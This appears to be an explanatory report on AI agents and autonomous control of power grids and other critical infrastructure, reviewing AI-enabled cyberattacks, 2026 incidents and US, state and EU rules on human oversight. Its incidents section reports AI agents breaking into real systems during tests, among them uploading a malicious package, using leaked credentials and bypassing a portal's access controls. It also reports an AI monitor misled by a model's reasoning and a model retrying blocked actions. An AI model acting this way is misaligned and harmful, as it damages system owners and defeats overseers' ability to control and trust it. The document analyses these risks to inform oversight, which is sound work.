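The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can carry out an attack. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated networks, one of which requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model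 already had access when it started.

Attackers have begun using AI tools on real targets. In January 2026, an intruder at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, relied heavily on Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, SecurityWeek reports. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that in August, US agencies warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers used in energy, water and agriculture, and called the scripts an active threat. The damage so far has been small. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) mentions changes in water pressure in some towns and precautionary advice to boil water.

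Attackers need knowledge of a plant as well as access to its computers to wreck it, which helps protect plants, but AI may be weakening this protection. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that engineers at industrial firms ask public AI models about problems with their operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment. The security company Kaspersky expects someone to use the accumulated knowledge against them, according to the same article. In a laboratory test by the security company Forescout, Claude helped adapt a known attack from one industrial controller to another, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that significant hurdles remained before AI could do this without human guidance.

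Scale is a further obstacle for attackers. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to cause $100 billion in damage, an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, which is about 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record. The main difficulty is coordinating attacks on dozens or hundreds of sites. Causing $10 billion in damage, the top estimate for the US cost of the 2003 blackout, looks much easier. This also gives grid companies a reason to be careful about autonomy, because if many of them installed the same AI controller, an attacker who compromised its supplier would no longer need to coordinate attacks on separate sites.

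Supporters of automation reply that defenders will need to act as fast as attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that future AI could run whole cyberattacks at machine speed and may favour attackers overall, partly because defenders may be unable to afford the best models everywhere at once. There is some evidence that AI helps defenders too. The AI company Hugging Face detected and analysed a 2026 break-in by an OpenAI agent "largely with AI of our own", as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Reports ‘Unprecedented’ Autonomous Hack by AI Agents*. Researchers at a US national laboratory used Claude to rehearse attacks on a simulated water plant much faster than usual, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

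The reply is convincing for detecting intruders, closing accounts and cutting off infected office computers. It is weaker for operational technology (OT), where unexpected commands can disrupt a plant even when they come from a defender. It also has little bearing on who should dispatch power stations, since a company can automate its network defence and still leave grid decisions to people. Much of the exposure also has a slower remedy that doesn't require AI. The hackers in the August warning were looking for controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, and a utility can disconnect those.

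### Two incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They were told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional company. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete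 replica, and stopped when it realised the mistake. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, the model usually kept attacking.

In July, Anthropic said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because of what they had been told. By September it had changed its view and named two faults in the models: "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that its actions have real effects, and "recklessness" in pursuit of a task. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

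These findings matter for the grid because agents learn to control it in simulators. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to treat their situation as simulated because so much of their training takes place in simulations. A grid agent with the same tendency could mistake a real emergency for a simulated one. Its designers could try to train the tendency out, but checking whether they had succeeded would be hard because any safe test is itself a simulation.

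Anthropic also ran its monitoring on the old transcripts. An AI monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real persuaded the monitor too. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. A control-room supervisor, human or AI, would be wise to judge an agent's commands and their measured effects before reading its explanation.

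In the second case, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data on Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the agent bypassed the portal's access controls. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered a forensic investigation. He said the government believed at that stage that the agent had not reached personal information, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026).

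The government learned of the breach only in September. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). Some of the delay arose in Canberra, judging by the emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The system's owner did not know for three months that an agent had been inside it, whereas the owner of a substation would need to know within minutes.

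None of these agents was in charge of infrastructure. Anthropic's models were taking hacking tests without their usual safeguards, and the Australian portal published statistics. The incidents are evidence that capable agents sometimes cross boundaries to finish a task, and that a boundary may not exist where its owner thinks it does. They are much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave if a grid operator gave it a narrow job and a few well-guarded commands.

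### The argument about losing control

Safety researchers use "loss of control" for a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system they depend on. In its sudden version, the argument has three premises:

1. An AI system may pursue something other than what its operators intend, and tests before release may fail to reveal this.
2. Operators have already given such a system control of equipment that a society cannot do without.
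3. The system can act faster than people can respond, or switching it off would itself cause serious harm.

People could therefore discover the problem too late to prevent the damage. Anthropic's incidents support the first premise, since the company says its testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The second is a choice that grid operators have not yet made. The third depends on engineering, because a grid with a tested fallback can survive switching the AI off.

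*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any sudden failure or hostile AI system. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's labour and cooperation. Each time AI replaces some of that labour because it is cheaper or better, people lose some influence, and those who hold back from using AI lose out to competitors. Eventually people may be unable to change course even if most want to.

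A successful AI controller could become harder to remove from a grid each year, even if nobody decides to make it permanent. Suppose the AI lets a group of lines safely carry 1,100 MW, while human operators could manage only 1,000 MW. New factories and data centres connect and use the extra 100 MW. Switching off the AI now means disconnecting 100 MW of customers, so managers postpone the annual test of manual operation, and the staff who remember how to run the lines by hand retire.

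The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It treats where people deploy a system as part of the risk, along with the system's abilities and tendencies. Critical infrastructure is among the most consequential places to deploy one. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, develops this point. It recommends limiting where companies deploy a system, what tools it can reach and what it has permission to do. Governments and companies can set these limits now, without first solving how to give an AI the right goals.

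For narrow controllers, critics have a good answer to the sudden version. BCOOLER chose 12 settings for a cooling plant. It could not open an account or break into a database, and nothing in its design represented a goal of staying on. Such a program can fail badly, but it will not resist its operators. The gradual version is harder to dismiss, because the lines in the example above would depend just as much on a narrow controller as on a general agent.

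Critics also say that permissions can be limited, as Apollo recommends. This is probably the best practical answer, though the 2026 incidents show how it can fail. Anthropic believed that its models had no internet access, but some did. When Anthropic later replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a program that blocks dangerous actions, the model often tried similar actions again. Limits on a grid agent should therefore be built into the equipment, for example through a command channel that can change only one battery's output. Someone other than the agent's supplier should test them.

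A more uncomfortable objection is that delaying AI controllers that could prevent blackouts would also lead to deaths, even though nobody could identify the victims. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City alone. However, AI has to be compared with the best alternative, which for the blackouts of 2003 and 2025 was simple automation. The objection will be stronger if AI proves able to prevent failures that simpler devices cannot.

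In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger transfer of power to AI. Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (25 November) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Axios stood by its report.

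Amodei said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Most grid control is a task in this sense. Keeping the frequency at 60 hertz, for example, raises no question of values. But when supply runs short, someone has to decide which districts lose power first, and whether a suburb with a hospital should take priority over a factory that employs half a town. Elected officials or regulators can set these priorities months in advance. An AI with autonomous control could then carry them out within seconds, and would need no authority to change them.

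## What the rules say about keeping a human in the loop

Few of the rules governments have written since 2024 for AI in critical infrastructure directly address whether it may act without human approval. Most call for companies to assess risks, keep some human oversight and prepare for failure. The European Union has gone furthest by making oversight a legal duty, but the duty does not start until December 2027 and does not require a human to approve each action. A California bill that would have required such approval at state agencies did not pass.

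### The Homeland Security framework

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board published a framework for AI in critical infrastructure on 14 November 2024, according to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). It covers 16 sectors and assigns responsibilities to five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. The responsibilities are voluntary, so companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

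The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) highlighted recommendations that infrastructure owners maintain strong cybersecurity around AI systems and be open with the public about their use. Developers are advised to support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. The advice is sensible, but it would not help a utility decide which actions its AI may take alone.

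Guidelines that DHS issued earlier in 2024 came closer to that question. Reed reports in *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* that they list autonomy, brittleness and inscrutability as common failures of AI design. A brittle system works only in familiar conditions, and an inscrutable one gives results that nobody can explain. Designers usually choose autonomy deliberately, so its place on the list makes most sense as a warning against giving a system more freedom than its task needs. As a remedy, DHS offered general risk management, in which a company lists its current and planned uses of AI, tests them repeatedly and puts resources into reducing the risks it finds.

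The framework soon lost its main sponsors. At its launch, Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary of homeland security, said all 23 board members supported it and he expected them to persuade other organisations to adopt it. He predicted it "will endure", according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the department's acting secretary dismissed all members of its advisory committees. A letter of protest published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the decision "brash and shortsighted". DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the board and seven other bodies from 7 March.

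The notice did not withdraw the framework, and CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, includes it in *Partner AI Publications*, a list of recommended reading. But a voluntary framework depends on people to promote it, and the board was meant to do that.

### NERC's advice and its binding standards

For grid control rooms, NERC's November 2024 white paper recommends that operators have "the final input" on actions an AI generates, and that designers build in the human's role so that it does not exist "in name only". Decision support and the co-pilot, two of the paper's three modes, follow this advice easily, but active control fits it poorly because an operator who can only override the program learns of an action after it has begun.

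The phrase "in name only" matters as much as the recommendation. An operator has a real final say only if they have enough time to examine a proposal, information from a source other than the AI, and permission to refuse without justifying the delay. Designers can build these conditions into a system, but not by adding an approval button to a finished product.

The white paper is advisory, but NERC's reliability standards are binding. The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout recommended making such standards mandatory, and Congress provided for this in 2005. A US utility that violates one can now be fined more than $1 million a day.

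The standards that NERC advanced in late 2026 in response to AI concern its use of electricity. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they would apply to data centres and other computing sites that draw at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kV or more. NERC submitted its proposal to federal regulators in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The standards treat AI as a large customer whose sudden changes in demand could destabilise the grid, and do not address its use as a controller.

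A utility that gave an AI control would still have to meet the general standards. One of them requires grid operators to staff their real-time desks with certified people, so a company could not leave the control room empty. However, the standard does not require those people to approve every action. If the AI overloaded a line, the utility would be responsible, as it would be for an employee's mistake. This gives utilities a strong reason to be cautious even where no standard mentions AI.

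The cybersecurity standards fit AI less well. *AI in the Control Room*, from the training company HSI, points out that they were not written for AI that teaches itself or is updated often. Utilities are therefore left to work out who certifies a model, how to check its accuracy against the physics of the grid, and how to keep track of updates. Tracking updates is especially difficult for a program like DeepMind's cooling system, which improved by training on new data, because the version that engineers tested may no longer be the one in use.

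### Guidance for operational technology

The most detailed advice is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA wrote it with the National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and covers learned controllers, language models and AI agents.

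The agencies advise companies to "limit active control" of equipment by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. They warn that an AI system may be too slow for the strict timing of industrial control, whereas supporters of autonomy usually treat speed as an advantage of AI. They can both be right, because a large model in a distant data centre may take seconds to answer, which is faster than a person but much slower than a relay.

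The guidance advises limiting direct action by AI but does not forbid it, and it also describes how to supervise an AI that acts directly. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, so the agencies suggest points at which a person must step in. A safety threshold, a reading from a separate sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger this step. For example, a company could let an AI adjust a pump within a normal range and require approval only when pressure approached a limit. The operator would then have far fewer requests to examine and more reason to examine each one.

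The agencies are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT because they can invent plausible but false information. By safety, the agencies mean physical safety, such as preventing a plant from injuring someone. They describe language models and agents as tools mainly for business networks, where a model might analyse data exported from the plant. Smaller predictive models typically work closer to the equipment.

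The recommended network design reflects the same preference, with the plant pushing data out to the AI without giving it standing access to the control network. A company that wants autonomous control has to give up part of this protection, as it would with a one-way link. The guidance's worked examples avoid the conflict because they involve only predictive maintenance. In one, a fictional company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and hopes to cut downtime by 25 percent. The agencies list premature replacement of equipment as the risk if the AI is wrong, which is a much smaller problem than a blackout.

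Any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies want companies to decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before they switch back, and to plan how to bypass or replace the system. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do when it is wrong. Such training would have helped FirstEnergy's operators in 2003. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so investigators can distinguish them from those of a person or an ordinary program.

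Some companies may acquire AI unintentionally, because suppliers now build it into industrial devices. The agencies urge buyers to demand details of these features and the ability to turn them off. They also suggest checking whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI.

However, the guidance is voluntary. It also describes gaps that a company cannot fill by itself: existing technical standards for AI mostly concern office IT, and it is still unclear whether tools that explain an AI's decisions are good enough for industrial use.

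### Montana, California and New York

State legislatures can make such advice binding, but their attempts so far have produced little. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly restricts the government's power to limit private computing. The original bill would also have required companies that let AI control critical infrastructure to be able to return it to human control. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the act. These companies now need only a risk management policy, which they may write after the system is running, and the act names no fine for failing to write one.

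The change removed the most useful part, a duty that would have required companies to keep manual operation possible. Describing the danger of losing manual operation in a policy does not ensure that companies preserve it.

California's SB 833 was much stricter but covered fewer organisations. It would have required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have people monitor their AI systems and approve the systems' actions. The bill could have covered the State Water Project, which a state department runs, but not privately owned utilities such as Pacific Gas and Electric, which supplies much of northern California. The Senate passed it 37–0, but an Assembly committee held it in August 2026, so the full Assembly did not vote on it. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that legislators objected to human approval.

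New York has started by auditing its utilities' use of AI. The audit does not specify when a person must approve an action, but it could still be a useful first step, since a regulator cannot sensibly limit autonomous control without knowing where companies use it.

### The EU AI Act

Morrison Foerster points out that the European Union's AI Act imposes legal requirements, while the DHS framework only makes recommendations. The Act's rules for high-risk AI cover any system used as a "safety component" in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the 2024 text, a component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property.

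That definition is open to argument. An explanatory passage in the Act describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed to run it, such as water pressure monitors. An AI that dispatched power stations would be essential to running the grid, so its supplier might claim that it was not a safety component. The supplier would probably lose, because the definition is wider than the explanation and carries more legal weight. But it would be strange for the rules to clearly cover a pressure monitor while leaving doubt about a program that runs the whole grid.

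Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for signs of trouble and interpret its output correctly. They must remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's decisions, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The developer must design the system to allow this oversight, and the company using it must assign the work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

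None of this requires a person to approve each action. An AI could adjust voltage across a region every second and comply, provided its supervisors could follow what it was doing and stop it safely. In grid-control terms, a human on the loop is enough for Article 14. The omission looks deliberate, because the same article does require human confirmation for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. At least two people must generally check a match before anyone acts on it.

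The stop button requirement is harder to meet for a grid controller than for a factory robot. The robot can halt, but supply and demand on a grid must stay balanced after the AI stops, so the controller's "safe state" has to include a working fallback.

A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems. Under the Act's original terms, most systems already in use on the starting date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore gives companies another 16 months to install AI that may never have to meet Article 14.

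### Is approval the right thing to require?

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that AI use in US critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks. They expect people to have fewer chances to intervene in time or reverse course as AI replaces staff. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems that they are still struggling with. Safeguards, they say, are cheaper to add now than after companies have built their operations around AI.

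The paper describes AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid. If that means operating the equipment, the evidence doesn't yet support it, because control-room tools still mostly forecast, search and advise. But the argument about timing holds. Europe's exemption for existing systems shows how early installations can escape later rules, and AI built into a supplier's device may be installed without a formal decision about its autonomy. Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. A controller in a remote data centre could lose power or its connection during the blackout it was supposed to manage.

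Lee (2026) complains in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial cybersecurity, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But he is right that monitoring should come first, because a requirement for human oversight achieves little if the human can't reliably see what the equipment is doing.

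That doesn't mean the law should require a person to approve everything. No one could have approved individual actions during the 24 seconds of the Iberian collapse. Even slow controllers produce more decisions than people can examine properly. BCOOLER chose a new group of settings every five minutes, or 288 groups a day. An operator who spent two minutes on each would need 9.6 hours a day to supervise one cooling plant, and would soon stop reading them. Approval would then mainly shift blame from the company that installed the AI to the operator.

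This objection is convincing for frequent, small adjustments but much weaker for decisions such as taking a major line out of service, where there is usually time to think. It also applies more to badly designed approval, which NERC had already warned about, than to human judgement. For fast controllers, a person can approve the limits in advance, and the law can require a fallback and a working way to stop the controller.

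A regulator could check whether either arrangement works by asking the utility for test results. If people approve the AI's actions, the utility could plant dangerous proposals in exercises and report how many its operators rejected. If the AI acts alone, the utility could switch it off once a year under realistic conditions and report what happened. These results would be harder to fake than a policy document and more informative than a log of approvals.

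### The measures compared

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Binding? | AI acting without approval | If ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS framework (2024) | Five groups, from AI developers to government | No | No specific limit among the main recommendations | No penalty |
| NERC white paper (2024) | Grid operators | No | Operators should have the final input | No penalty, but binding grid standards still apply |
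| Joint OT guidance (2025) | Infrastructure owners and operators | No | Limit it, and keep a fallback | No penalty |
| Montana act (2025) | Companies whose AI controls critical infrastructure | Yes | Allowed, with a risk policy | No fine named |
| California SB 833 | State agencies in charge of critical infrastructure | No, it did not pass | Would have required human approval | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers and users of AI safety components | From December 2027 | Allowed if people can understand, override and stop the AI | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
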